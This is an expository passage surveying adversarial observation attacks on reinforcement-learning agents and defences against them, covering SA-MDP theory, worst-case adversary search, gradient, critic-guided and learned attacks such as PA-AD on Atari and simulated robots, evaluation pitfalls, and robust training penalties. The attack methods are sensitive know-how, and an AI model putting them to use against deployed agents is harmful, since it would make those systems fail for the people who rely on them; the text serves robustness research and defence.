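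Counting also improves the guarantee for an agent that doesn't know where it starts. If it stays for 40 steps, moves, stays for another 69, moves again and then stays for good, it earns 66.6, 66.2 and 66.2 from the three states. This deterministic plan beats the coin from every starting state. No plan can guarantee more than 66.7 in total. If all three starts are equally likely and the adversary always shows $S_1$, the three states remain equally likely after either action, so the agent can expect at most 2/3 per step.

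Zhang and colleagues left open whether policies with memory could restore an optimum from every state. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, used the same three states to prove that such policies cannot. A policy that is best from every state must earn 100 from $S_3$ and at least 50 from $S_1$. Suppose the agent starts in $S_1$ and the adversary shows the true state. To earn anything, the agent must eventually move, so for some $n$ it moves with positive probability after seeing $S_1$ exactly $n$ times and staying each time before. Now suppose the agent starts in $S_3$ and the adversary shows $S_1$ for $n$ steps. The agent remembers the same observations and actions as before, so it again moves with positive probability. That move forfeits a reward, so the policy earns less than 100 from $S_3$.

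Waiting longer before moving does not remove the trade-off. A policy that stays for $n$ steps, moves once and stays from then on earns $100\beta^n$ from $S_1$ and $100(1-\beta^n)$ from $S_3$, which add up to 100 for every $n$.

### A best policy for a given start

What one can have is a best policy for a given probability distribution $b$ over starting states. For finite SA-MDPs in which both sides remember everything they have seen and done, Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that

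$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu} V(b;\pi,\nu) = \min_{\nu}\max_{\pi} V(b;\pi,\nu),$$

where both players may randomise and use their memories. It follows that the policies with the best worst-case value from $b$ are exactly those that form part of a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. At least one such pair exists.

For a finite number of steps, this follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem and a result of Kuhn's that lets a player with perfect memory randomise at each step instead of choosing a whole plan in advance. The infinite case follows by taking limits, because discounting makes distant rewards negligible. At $\beta = 0.99$ and with rewards of at most 1, all rewards after step 1,000 together contribute less than 0.005.

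The designer loses nothing by letting the adversary know the policy, as long as the coin flips stay private. In the three-state example with equally likely starts, always staying is an equilibrium policy with value 66.7, and the adversary's equilibrium strategy is to always show $S_1$. If the agent is certain to start in $S_1$, the equilibrium policy is to move once and then stay, with value 100. So despite the non-existence result, a designer who can say how likely each start is has a well-defined problem. Without those probabilities, the designer has to choose how to weigh the starts against each other.

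### Splitting each move into two half-steps

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, had already written the defence problem as a partially observable game in which the players take turns. They noted that the best defence generally depends on history, and that any solver for zero-sum games of this type would find it. But they also showed that computing even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard when the adversary can falsify observations, so no algorithm is likely to be fast on all instances. Their fast algorithms cover only attacks on states, actions and rewards.

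(Their illustration suggests a simpler defence where the threat is local. An agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid with lava in some cells, and attacks are possible only in two corner regions. On its usual route the agent earns 3 without an attack and −100 when an adversary falsifies its position. A route that squeezes between the two regions still earns 3 under attack.)

Kaplowitz and colleagues convert the SA-MDP into a *one-sided partially observable stochastic game*, for which Horák and colleagues had published a solver in 2023. In such a game, one player sees everything and the other sees only its own actions and a stream of observations. The obstacle to the conversion is that both players in this kind of game move at the same time, whereas the agent in an SA-MDP acts after receiving the observation.

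The remedy is to give every state $s$ a copy $\bar s$ and to split each move into two half-steps. In $s$, the adversary chooses an observation from $B(s)$ while the agent has only a dummy action, and the game passes to $\bar s$. In $\bar s$, the agent chooses its real action while the adversary has only a dummy, and the game passes to the next true state with the original probabilities. Each half-step is discounted by $\sqrt\beta$, and the reward, which falls on the second half-step, is divided by $\sqrt\beta$ to compensate:

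$$(\sqrt\beta)^{2t+1}\cdot\frac{R}{\sqrt\beta} = \beta^t R.$$

Strategies in the SA-MDP and the converted game correspond one-to-one, with the same payoffs, so an approximate equilibrium of the converted game gives an equally accurate one for the SA-MDP.

The solver keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of the game for each *belief*, a probability distribution over the true states. It repeatedly plays forward to the beliefs where the gap between the bounds matters most, tightens the bounds there, and stops when the gap at the starting belief is below a chosen tolerance. The lower bound comes with a policy that achieves it against every adversary. To follow this policy, the agent keeps a list with one number per possible state, the future reward it has secured if that state is the true one, and replaces the list after each action and observation. The agent doesn't need to know its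 belief, which would require knowing the adversary's strategy.

### From a two-step game to Atari Freeway

The smallest case shows that memory can favour the adversary. The agent starts in a known state and chooses A or B. A leads to Y or Z and B leads to X or Y, with equal probability in each case. The adversary can show the true state, or it can show X as Y, Y as Z, and Z as X. The agent then acts once more, and a bold action earns 2 in Y but loses 2 in X or Z, while safe alternatives earn 0 in X or Z and lose 1 in Y.

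To make the observation useless, the adversary should report "Z" in both possible states after A and "Y" in both after B. An adversary that remembers the agent's choice can do this, and the agent's best expected payoff is then 0, which it can guarantee by ignoring the observation and acting boldly. A memoryless adversary must use the same rule for state Y after either choice, and any rule reveals some information about the state after A or after B. It does best by reporting Y truthfully half the time, which lets the agent earn 0.25. Evaluating this agent only against memoryless adversaries would therefore overstate its safety. The solver recovered both values almost exactly.

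Kaplowitz and colleagues then measured running times on randomly generated games with four actions per step:

| Depth (steps) | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 743 | 0.08 s |
| 6 | 12,263 | 1.5 s |
| 8 | 196,583 | 52 s |
| 10 | 3.1 million | 2,200 s |

Every two extra steps multiplied the time by roughly 20 to 40, so at this rate a depth of 12 would take about a day. Memory is the tighter limit, since the largest game already needed 8.6 gigabytes.

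Games with more structure can be much easier. The largest test used the Atari game Freeway over 12 decisions, each held for 30 frames. With the standard start the result was trivial, because the game always began the same way and the agent could play a fixed sequence of actions without looking at the screen. The researchers then let the game run for a random time first and searched for two starting screens that an adversary could pass off as each other. They found two equally likely starts at a Euclidean distance of 487 and set the adversary's budget to 500, or about 2.7 grey levels per pixel if the adversary spreads it evenly.

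Without an adversary, the agent's value was 0.857. With one, it was 0.817 when both sides had memory and about 0.759 when neither did. Giving both sides memory recovered more than half of the value the memoryless agent lost to the attack. Merging equivalent situations shrank the game enough that solving it took only two seconds.

The solver's bounds place the value with memory between 0.8166 and 0.8169, but the memoryless value is an approximation without such bounds. The test also covers only 360 frames and two starts that the researchers chose because they were easy to confuse, so we can't infer from it how much memory would help over a full game. For larger problems, they suggest replacing the exact solver with approximate ones, including neural networks trained by self-play, though this would lose the guarantee.

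### When the ordinary optimum is already robust

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, reach what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They prove that an optimal robust policy exists, that it can be deterministic and memoryless, and that it is simply the ordinary optimum. The proof depends on a *consistency assumption*. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best return available after action $a$ in state $s$ without an attack. The assumption is that

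$$\arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a) \quad\text{for every } s \text{ and every } \hat s \in B(s).$$

Under this assumption, the adversary can only show states that have the same best action as the true state. An agent that follows the policy that is optimal without an adversary therefore acts correctly whatever it sees, and no policy can do better. This does not contradict the three-state example, which violates the assumption because moving is best in $S_1$, staying is best in $S_2$, and the adversary may swap the two states.

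The assumption excludes much more than such toy cases. Suppose any two states are linked by a chain of states, each within $\varepsilon$ of the next, as positions on a road are. Under the assumption, neighbouring states share their best actions, so all states do, and the agent would not need to observe anything. Taken literally, the assumption allows interesting problems only if gaps wider than $\varepsilon$ separate the states that need different actions.

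Li and colleagues defend the assumption as a good approximation, arguing that states that violate it are rare. If $Q^*$ is continuous, every violating state lies within $\varepsilon$ of a state where two actions tie for best. They conclude that in $d$ dimensions the violating states occupy a volume of order $\varepsilon^d$, which is tiny for an image with thousands of pixels. But they prove this bound only when the number of ties is finite. In two or more dimensions, ties usually form a boundary between regions where different actions are best. On a square field 10 metres wide, with "turn left" best on one half and "turn right" on the other, an error of 0.1 metres makes a strip 0.2 metres wide ambiguous. The strip covers 2 percent of the field, and its area shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, not $\varepsilon^2$ as the bound would imply.

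For images the share can be large. Suppose 84 × 84 images are random, with pixel brightness between 0 and 1, and the best action depends on whether the average brightness exceeds 0.5. An adversary that can change each pixel by 1/255 can push about three quarters of these images across the boundary. Game screens are not random images, so this figure is not an estimate for Atari, but it shows that a small $\varepsilon$ does not by itself make violations rare. Volume is also the wrong measure if the agent spends its time near a boundary. For example, a vehicle that follows a line by steering left or right is nearly always close to the place where the best action changes.

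There is a better argument for their conclusion, which is that mistakes near a tie are cheap. If $Q^*$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then an action that is best for the displayed state is worth at most $2L\varepsilon$ less than the best action for the true one. Over a whole run the ordinary optimum therefore loses at most

$$\frac{2L\varepsilon}{1-\beta},$$

without any consistency assumption. At $\beta = 0.99$ this is $200L\varepsilon$. The bound is only useful where $Q^*$ is smooth. At the edge of a cliff a small step changes the return a great deal, and there the ordinary optimum can fail badly.

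A follow-up paper, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), makes the assumption part of the problem definition. It defines an intrinsic SA-MDP, in which the adversary can only show the agent states that have the same best action as the true state. The existence theorem still holds, but by construction this adversary cannot harm the ordinary optimal policy. The paper treats the difference from the full SA-MDP as negligible in complex environments, for the same reasons as before.

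#### Why trained agents fail anyway

Li and colleagues (2024) convincingly explain why standard agents collapse under attack even if the ordinary optimum they aim for is robust. Training reduces the *average* error of a learned $Q$, which can be small even when the errors in very small regions are large. Li and colleagues construct a problem in which a learned $Q$ has an arbitrarily small average error and gives good actions almost everywhere, yet every state has a neighbour within $\varepsilon$ where it gives a wrong one. If the *largest* error is small, only states near a true boundary remain vulnerable.

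They could not compute the largest error exactly, so they trained on the largest error within each perturbation set and gave the worst samples more weight. The attack in the table takes ten steps to search for pixel changes of up to 1/255 that make the agent choose a different action. The last column gives the share of frames in which no change of that size can alter the action.

| Game | Trained on average error: no attack / attack | Trained on largest error: no attack / attack | Frames with a guaranteed action |
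|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 98.5% |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0.0 | 33.3 / 33.2 | 98.1% |
| BankHeist | 1,326 / 27 | 1,356 / 1,357 | 96.9% |
| RoadRunner | 43,795 / 0 | 49,500 / 48,230 | 94.7% |

At this budget, robustness reduced performance very little in these four games. The guaranteed actions are better evidence than the scores, which depend on how good the attack was. Still, 1/255 is the smallest change that an 8-bit image can register. In the Freeway test of Kaplowitz and colleagues, even the best policy with memory lost 0.04 to the adversary. The consistency assumption implies zero loss, so it fails there. Their budget limits the total change rather than the change per pixel, so an adversary can alter a few pixels a lot.

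### How the SA-MDP differs from the output-feedback game

In both the SA-MDP and the output-feedback H-infinity game, the adversary knows more than the agent, and the unknown starting state poses a problem. Bernhard's game addresses this problem by assigning a penalty to each starting state in advance. This penalty has the same role as the distribution $b$ in the result of Kaplowitz and colleagues.

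The H-infinity controller summarizes its whole history in the cost-to-come, whereas most work on SA-MDPs assumes that neither the agent nor the adversary has memory. The main exception in practice is recurrent policies, which carry a learned memory from step to step.

The memoryless agent cannot track the losses it would have accumulated from each possible start, and the plan with 40 and 69 steps of staying shows why this matters. If each missed reward counts as a loss, an agent that began in $S_1$ has lost 33 after 40 steps, and one that began elsewhere has lost nothing. Under the plan, the agent then moves so that further losses fall on a different start. A cost-to-come function tracks these losses, which makes it useful here even though the observations are worthless.

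The other difference is whether the adversary faces a hard limit or a penalty. In the three-state example, every state is worth 100 to an agent that sees the true state. One wrong action therefore loses exactly 1, because the agent misses one reward and continues from a state that is again worth 100. The ordinary optimal policy thus earns at least 100 minus the discounted number of false observations, from every starting state and against any adversary, with or without memory. If the adversary incurs a penalty of more than 1 for each false observation, it gains nothing by lying, and the ordinary optimal policy is best from all three states at once. The impossibility proof then fails because it requires an adversary that can show $S_1$ for $n$ steps without penalty.

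Like an attenuation level, this guarantee bounds the damage in proportion to the adversary's effort. It is strong against an attacker who can falsify a few readings. If the attacker falsifies all of them, the discounted number of false observations reaches 100 and the guarantee drops to 0, the same as under the hard limit.

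## Finding the worst adversary for a given agent

Finding out how badly a finished agent can do requires searching for the adversary that hurts it most. This is easier than finding a robust policy, because once a memoryless policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP, and a finite MDP always has an optimal policy.

### The adversary's own decision process

Zhang and colleagues proved this in 2020. In the adversary's MDP, the states are the true states and the actions are the observations that the adversary may show. The agent reacts as its policy dictates, so it is simply part of the environment:

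$$\hat p(s' \mid s, \hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, p(s' \mid s, a).$$

The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's reward, so the worst adversary never needs to randomise, although the agent may have to.

The Bellman operator for this problem takes a guess $V$ at the agent's worst-case value and returns a better one:

$$(\mathcal{L}V)(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,[R(s,a,s') + \beta V(s')].$$

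From any starting guess, repeated application of the operator converges to the worst-case value. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state, their discounted futures differ by at most $\beta d$, and neither averaging nor taking a minimum can widen that gap. Each application therefore multiplies the largest difference between the guesses by at most $\beta$, which makes the operator a *contraction*. At $\beta = 0.99$, the error at least halves every 69 iterations.

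Suppose a vehicle should drive one metre from a wall and can be either one or two metres away. When it reads 1 it keeps its distance, and when it reads 2 it moves a metre closer. It earns 1 for a step that ends one metre from the wall and 0.5 for a step that ends two metres away. Hitting the wall earns nothing and ends the run. The adversary may show either reading. With a discount factor of $\beta = 0.9$ and no attack, the vehicle earns a discounted total of 10 from both positions.

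| Iteration | Value at 1 m | At 2 m if the adversary shows 1 | At 2 m if the adversary shows 2 | Value at 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.355 | 1 | 1 |

When the vehicle is one metre from the wall, the adversary shows 2, and the vehicle drives into the wall. At two metres, the adversary's best choice in the first two iterations is to show 1, which keeps the vehicle where it earns less. By the third iteration, the adversary does better by showing the true distance, because the vehicle then moves closer, earns its full reward once, and crashes on the next step. A fourth iteration produces no further change.

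An adversary that minimised only the next reward would hold the vehicle at two metres forever. The agent would then collect 5, instead of the 1 it collects against the worst adversary, so testing only against a short-sighted adversary can badly understate the danger.

An agent's vulnerability doesn't always come from a neural network. In a small gridworld, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked a policy that used no neural network and was exactly optimal without an adversary. The worst adversary shifted the agent's observed position by one cell, which repeatedly led the agent into traps and kept it from its goal.

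Exact iteration requires a list of all states and a model of the dynamics. Neither is available for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with 111 observed coordinates, so attackers of trained agents have to approximate the worst adversary.

### Gradient attacks on a single step

The cheapest approach ignores the future. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, borrowed the fast gradient sign method from image classification:

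$$\hat s = s + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(s)\big).$$

Here $J$ is low when the policy puts nearly all its probability on the action it currently ranks highest. The attack moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises $J$. This requires one gradient per frame and the weights of the agent's network.

Tiny changes to each pixel are enough because there are so many pixels. The agents in this study saw four images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If the slope of the network's output with respect to each number is 0.01 in size, then changing every number by 0.001 in the direction that raises the output shifts it by 0.28. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift it by 0.0017. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), by Kos and Song, likewise found gradient perturbations to be orders of magnitude more effective than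 random noise on Pong. It also used the agent's value function to choose which frames to perturb, which was more efficient than attacking all of them.

In many of the tests by Huang and colleagues, perturbations with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ cut an Atari agent's return by half or more. This $\varepsilon$ is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so rounding would erase a change that small on the screen. An attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the agent's software. Perturbations computed without the agent's weights, using another network trained for the same game, did less damage, but the damage was still substantial in most games.

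The usual refinement of the one-step attack is to take several smaller gradient steps and return to the permitted set after each one. The result can depend on where the search begins, so *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) repeated the search from five random starting points and kept the lowest success rate. But a more thorough search helps only if its objective matches the damage, and making an agent abandon its preferred action doesn't always make it choose a damaging one. In *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark and software library, a standard agent on a lunar-landing task kept 79 percent of its unattacked score under the one-step attack and 85 percent under the iterated one.

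### Using a critic to measure the damage

A *critic* is a learned estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return after action $a$ in state $s$. Pattanaik and colleagues used one in 2018 to steer the search towards costly actions. In the form that Zhang and colleagues corrected in 2020, the attack repeats

$$\hat s^{\,k+1} = \mathrm{proj}_{B(s)}\Big[\hat s^{\,k} - \eta\,\nabla_{\hat s^{\,k}}\, Q\big(s, \pi(\hat s^{\,k})\big)\Big],$$

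where $\eta$ is a step size and the projection returns the result to $B(s)$. The true state $s$ stays fixed inside $Q$, because only the observation moves. The original version moved both, and worked less well.

This attack relies on a critic, and a poorly trained critic gives useless directions. The critic left over from training may also not suit the purpose. PPO, the algorithm behind many of the agents in these experiments, learns the value of states but not of actions. An attacker can still look for the observation with the lowest estimated value, but an observation that looks like a bad situation may not provoke a bad action in the true state.

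Even with a perfect critic, a critic-guided attacker can miss the worst attack, because an ordinary critic estimates returns as if the attack ended after the current step. In the vehicle example, the critic's value is 9.5 for holding at two metres and 10 for moving closer. The attacker therefore keeps the vehicle at two metres, and the agent earns 5, five times its worst-case value. If the attacker then learned a new critic from runs under this attack, the values would be 5 for holding and 1 for moving closer, and the attacker would switch to the worst attack.

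Zhang and colleagues proposed two attacks that do not need the critic from training. *Maximal action difference* looks for the observation that changes the action most:

$$\max_{\hat s \in B(s)}\ \big(\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\big).$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the policy's mean action and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of its actions around that mean. The gradient is zero at the true state, so the search adds noise to move away from that state. The attack needs the policy's weights but uses no information about rewards, so it cannot distinguish a large harmless change in action from a large harmful one.

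*Robust Sarsa* trains a fresh critic by watching the finished agent. Its loss over recorded steps is

$$\sum_i \big[r_i + \beta Q(s_i',a_i') - Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat a \in B(a_i)} \big[Q(s_i,\hat a) - Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2.$$

The first sum makes the critic consistent with the rewards that the agent received. The second, with weight $\lambda$, penalises sharp changes in value between nearly identical actions. Without it, the critic may wrongly assign low values to some harmless actions, and the attack would then steer the agent towards them.

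An experiment by Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, shows how much the adversary's objective matters. A standard agent in a small navigation task earned an average return of 4.08 without an attack and 4.06 under a ten-step gradient attack on its preferred action. Its return fell to −20.75 when the adversary instead drew 32 candidate observations at each step and showed the agent the one that led to the action with the lowest estimated value in the true state.

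### An adversary trained by reinforcement learning

Since the adversary's problem is an MDP, any reinforcement learning algorithm can be applied to it, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2021. Their adversary is a neural network that receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which is clipped to the permitted set. The agent acts on the perturbed observation, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. Training requires many runs of the agent but no access to its weights or gradients. Because the adversary learns from whole runs, it can give up a little immediate reward to cause the agent a large loss later.

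The 2021 comparison used PPO agents without any defence on four simulated robots. Each figure is an average over 50 episodes:

| Robot | ε | No attack | Random noise | Critic-guided | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
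| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the critic-guided attack did less damage than random noise. The Robust Sarsa attack almost stopped Ant and HalfCheetah. The learned adversary made them run backwards, which is why their rewards are negative.

To find attacks this strong, the researchers trained between 100 and 200 adversaries per agent with different learning settings and reported the most damaging one. Robust Sarsa required training 30 critics per agent.

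### Dividing the work between a director and an actor

For an agent that sees images, a learned adversary has to choose thousands of pixel values at every step. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, observed that the pixels matter only through the action they cause, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions. Their attack, PA-AD, therefore splits the task. A *director*, trained by reinforcement learning, decides how the agent's behaviour should change. An *actor*, which is a gradient search and involves no learning, finds the observation that comes closest to producing that change. If the director asks for action $\hat a$ from a robot, the actor solves

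$$\min_{\hat s \in B(s)}\ \lVert \pi(\hat s) - \hat a \rVert.$$

For an agent that chooses its actions at random, the director picks a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far that way as the budget allows. The adversary loses nothing by going to the limit because, if the future is held fixed, the expected return is linear in the action probabilities, so a harmful shift does more harm the further it goes. Sun and colleagues prove that the best director yields the worst possible adversary if the actor solves its own problem exactly, though in practice the actor's solution is approximate.

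The advantage is largest for images. These are average scores of standard agents, trained with deep Q-learning in the first three games and with another common algorithm, A2C, in Breakout:

| Game | ε | No attack | Gradient attack on the preferred action | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 20 | −21 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 43,615 | 0 |
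| Breakout | 0.0005 | 356 | 86 | 353 | 44 |

The ordinary learned adversary had the same number of training steps as PA-AD but learned almost nothing useful. (All of these perturbations are again too small to survive rounding to 8 bits.)

The results were closer on the robots. PA-AD reduced the agent's reward to 160 on Hopper, 804 on Walker2d and −2,580 on Ant, all lower than under the learned adversary. On HalfCheetah, the learned adversary reduced the reward further, to −660 compared with −356 for PA-AD.

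PA-AD also exposed weaknesses in agents that had seemed robust. An Ant agent trained with the 2020 defence of Zhang and colleagues earned a reward of 2,511 under the learned adversary and −1,296 under PA-AD. With their 2021 defence, which adds a memory and training against a learned adversary, the reward fell from 3,765 to 220.

All these attacks read the true state at every step. They differ in what else they require:

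| Attack | What else the attacker needs | Preparation | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient | Weights of the agent or of a similar one | None, if the weights are available | One gradient |
| Critic-guided | Weights and a critic | None, if a critic exists | Several gradients |
| Maximal action difference | Weights | None | Several gradients |
| Robust Sarsa | Weights and recorded runs with rewards | Train a critic | Several gradients |
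| Learned adversary | Many runs of the agent, with rewards | Train an adversary | One pass through its network |
| PA-AD | Weights and many runs, with rewards | Train a director | One pass and a gradient search |

The learned adversary therefore suits an outsider who can run a copy of the agent but cannot see its weights. A developer testing their own agent has the weights and can use any of the methods.

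### What recent evaluations use

No single attack is reliably the strongest. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, ran six attacks on the same four robots. Against standard agents, the learned adversary lowered reward the most on Hopper (to 79) and HalfCheetah (to −213), and PA-AD lowered it the most on Walker2d (to 336) and Ant (to −3,107). PA-AD left the Hopper agent with a reward of 823, although it had brought a similar agent down to 160 in the earlier study. Against a Hopper agent trained to withstand attacks, the older Robust Sarsa attack was strongest, lowering reward from 2,101 to 1,001, while PA-AD lowered it only to 1,799.

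Careful evaluations therefore report the lowest result over a large collection of attackers. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests each defence on each robot against 2,328 attackers: 1,296 from PA-AD, 600 ordinary learned adversaries and 432 from Robust Sarsa. Each attacker plays 1,000 episodes. Testing one defence on one robot takes about 1,382 CPU-hours, or 58 days on a single processor. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports 8,292 CPU-hours per environment for six methods, exactly six times as much, so the two papers probably share a protocol.

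Testing every candidate agent in full would take too much computation. Both papers first discard weak candidates using a few dozen attackers at most, then run the full collection on the rest and report the agent that did best. This introduces a bias because the same attackers are used to choose the agent and to compute its final score. An agent with weaknesses these attackers miss is more likely to be chosen. Zhang and colleagues avoided some of this bias in 2021 by training 21 agents per method and reporting the one with median robustness.

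Weak agents can also make an evaluation misleading. In the lunar-landing test of *RoAd-RL*, one PPO agent scored 28 percent higher under the one-step attack than without it. *RoAd-RL* explains that the agent was hardly better than random without the attack, so noise sometimes helped, and warns against reading the score as robustness.

A larger collection doesn't help against attacks of a different kind. The diffusion-guided attack by Sun and colleagues (2025) lowered the scores of all five defences tested, including a history-based one that had largely withstood PA-AD.

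### Why a learned adversary gives only an upper bound

The worst-case value is a minimum over all permitted adversaries, so for any particular adversary $\nu$

$$V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s) \ \ge\ \underline V_\pi(s).$$

An attack that reduces an agent's return to 3,765 proves that its worst-case return is at most 3,765. The worst case could be much lower, as shown by the Ant agent whose return later fell to 220. Exact iteration can approach the worst-case return from below. In the vehicle example, the values rose from 0 to 1, so stopping early would have given a safe underestimate.

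A learned adversary attains the minimum if training finds the optimal policy of its MDP, but reinforcement learning with neural networks does not guarantee this. Zhang and colleagues therefore put "optimal" in quotation marks. In their full results for seven kinds of agent on four robots, Robust Sarsa did more damage than the "optimal" attack in five of 28 cases. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, since each average covers only 50 episodes.

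The CartPole task, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps, shows how training an attacker can fail. Venkatesh and colleagues attacked five agents that guard against the worst state consistent with their observations. Against four of them, the learned attacker never ended an episode early during its training, so it had no signal to learn from. They rightly did not count those results as evidence of robustness. The fifth agent also scored a perfect 500, but its score fell to 100 when they rewarded a new attacker for tilting the pole and moving the cart off centre.

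An adversary may also lack information that it needs. If the agent has a memory, the state of the adversary's MDP must include that memory. On a 5 × 5 grid, Venkatesh and colleagues tested an agent that keeps a list of the positions it might be in. Attackers that saw only the true position brought its average return to −159, while attackers that also saw the list brought it to −435.

Even those attackers were far from optimal. The agent was so cautious that it averaged −687 with no attack. Every attacker could show the true position at each step, so an optimal one would have held the agent's average to −687 or lower. The attackers had trained against three other copies of the agent, which may explain part of the shortfall. Venkatesh and colleagues accounted for the shortfall by including "no attack" among the attacks when they took the minimum.

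Sampling error can work in the opposite direction. Suppose 200 adversaries are equally strong and the agent's return varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 900. If each adversary plays 50 episodes, the lowest of the 200 averages will typically fall about 350 below the true mean by chance. The reported minimum may then be lower than the agent's true mean return against any of these adversaries, so it is no longer a dependable upper bound. Running the strongest adversary again on fresh episodes removes this error and takes little extra computation.

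## Training the policy to change little when the observation changes

Many attacks succeed because a tiny change in the observation produces a large change in the action. One defence is to add a penalty, called a *regulariser*, that discourages such large changes during training. Zhang and colleagues derived theirs in 2020 from a bound on how much an attack can reduce the policy's expected total reward.

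### What a change of action can cost

The bound uses the *total variation distance* $D_{TV}$ between two probability distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If a driver brakes with probability 0.7 after one observation and 0.6 after another, and otherwise coasts, the distance is 0.1. For every policy,

$$\max_s\,[V_\pi(s)-\underline V_\pi(s)] \le \alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\Big[1+\frac{\beta}{(1-\beta)^2}\Big]\max|R|.$$

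At $\beta = 0.99$, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times the largest reward. If rewards are never negative, the return lies between 0 and 100 times the largest reward, so no attack can reduce it by more than that range. The bound is therefore uninformative once the distance exceeds about 0.005. For a policy with a single Gaussian action, shifting the mean by about 1/80 of a standard deviation is enough to reach that distance.

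The constant is also slightly too small. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects it to $2\max|R|/(1-\beta)^2$, or 20,000 times the largest reward at $\beta = 0.99$. This value follows from treating the attacked policy as another policy in the same MDP. In a state where the two policies differ by $D$, one step under the attacked policy lowers the return by at most $D$ times the gap between the best and worst possible returns. That gap is at most $2\max|R|/(1-\beta)$, and multiplying it by the discounted number of steps, $1/(1-\beta)$, gives the corrected constant. The corrected theorem also replaces the largest distance over all states with the average over the states that the agent visits when nobody attacks it.

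Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step as long as it takes the safe action. If it takes the other, fatal action, it loses 1 at that step and at every later one. Without an attack, the agent always takes the safe action and earns 100. The adversary can show the agent an observation that makes it take the fatal action with probability $D$.

| $D$ | Actual loss | Original bound | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|
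| 0.00001 | 0.1998 | 0.1980 | 0.2000 |
| 0.001 | 18.2 | 19.8 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 100.5 | 198 | 200 |

In the top row, the loss exceeds the original bound. The example also shows why the constant has to be so large. The theorem covers tasks in which a single mistake is fatal, and in the example a one percent chance of error per step eliminates the whole return. In most tasks a mistake does less damage, so the bound greatly overstates the loss. The bound is a reason to keep the distance small, but it guarantees very little about a trained agent.

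### The penalties

For PPO with Gaussian actions, Zhang and colleagues replace the total variation distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, since $D_{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. If the covariance $\Sigma$ does not depend on the state, the penalty becomes

$$\frac12\sum_s \max_{\hat s\in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big),$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the mean action and the sum runs over recorded states. This is the quantity that the maximal action difference attack tries to raise. The training algorithm, SA-PPO, adds the penalty to the usual loss with a weight that the designer chooses.

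DDPG, another algorithm for continuous actions, learns a deterministic policy. Two different deterministic actions have a total variation distance of 1 however close they are, so Zhang and colleagues treat each action as if it had a little Gaussian noise added. The distance is then roughly proportional to the gap between the actions, and SA-DDPG penalises the largest gap within each perturbation set.

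Deep Q-learning chooses the action with the highest estimated return $Q$, so an observation either changes the choice or leaves it alone. Let $a^*$ be the preferred action in the true state. SA-DQN adds the penalty

$$\sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\,-c\Big\}.$$

If $c = 1$ and the preferred action leads by only 0.3 at the worst observation, the term is −0.3 and training increases the lead. Once the lead passes 1, the term stays at −1 and no longer affects training. Without this floor, the penalty could keep increasing the differences between $Q$ values for no benefit.

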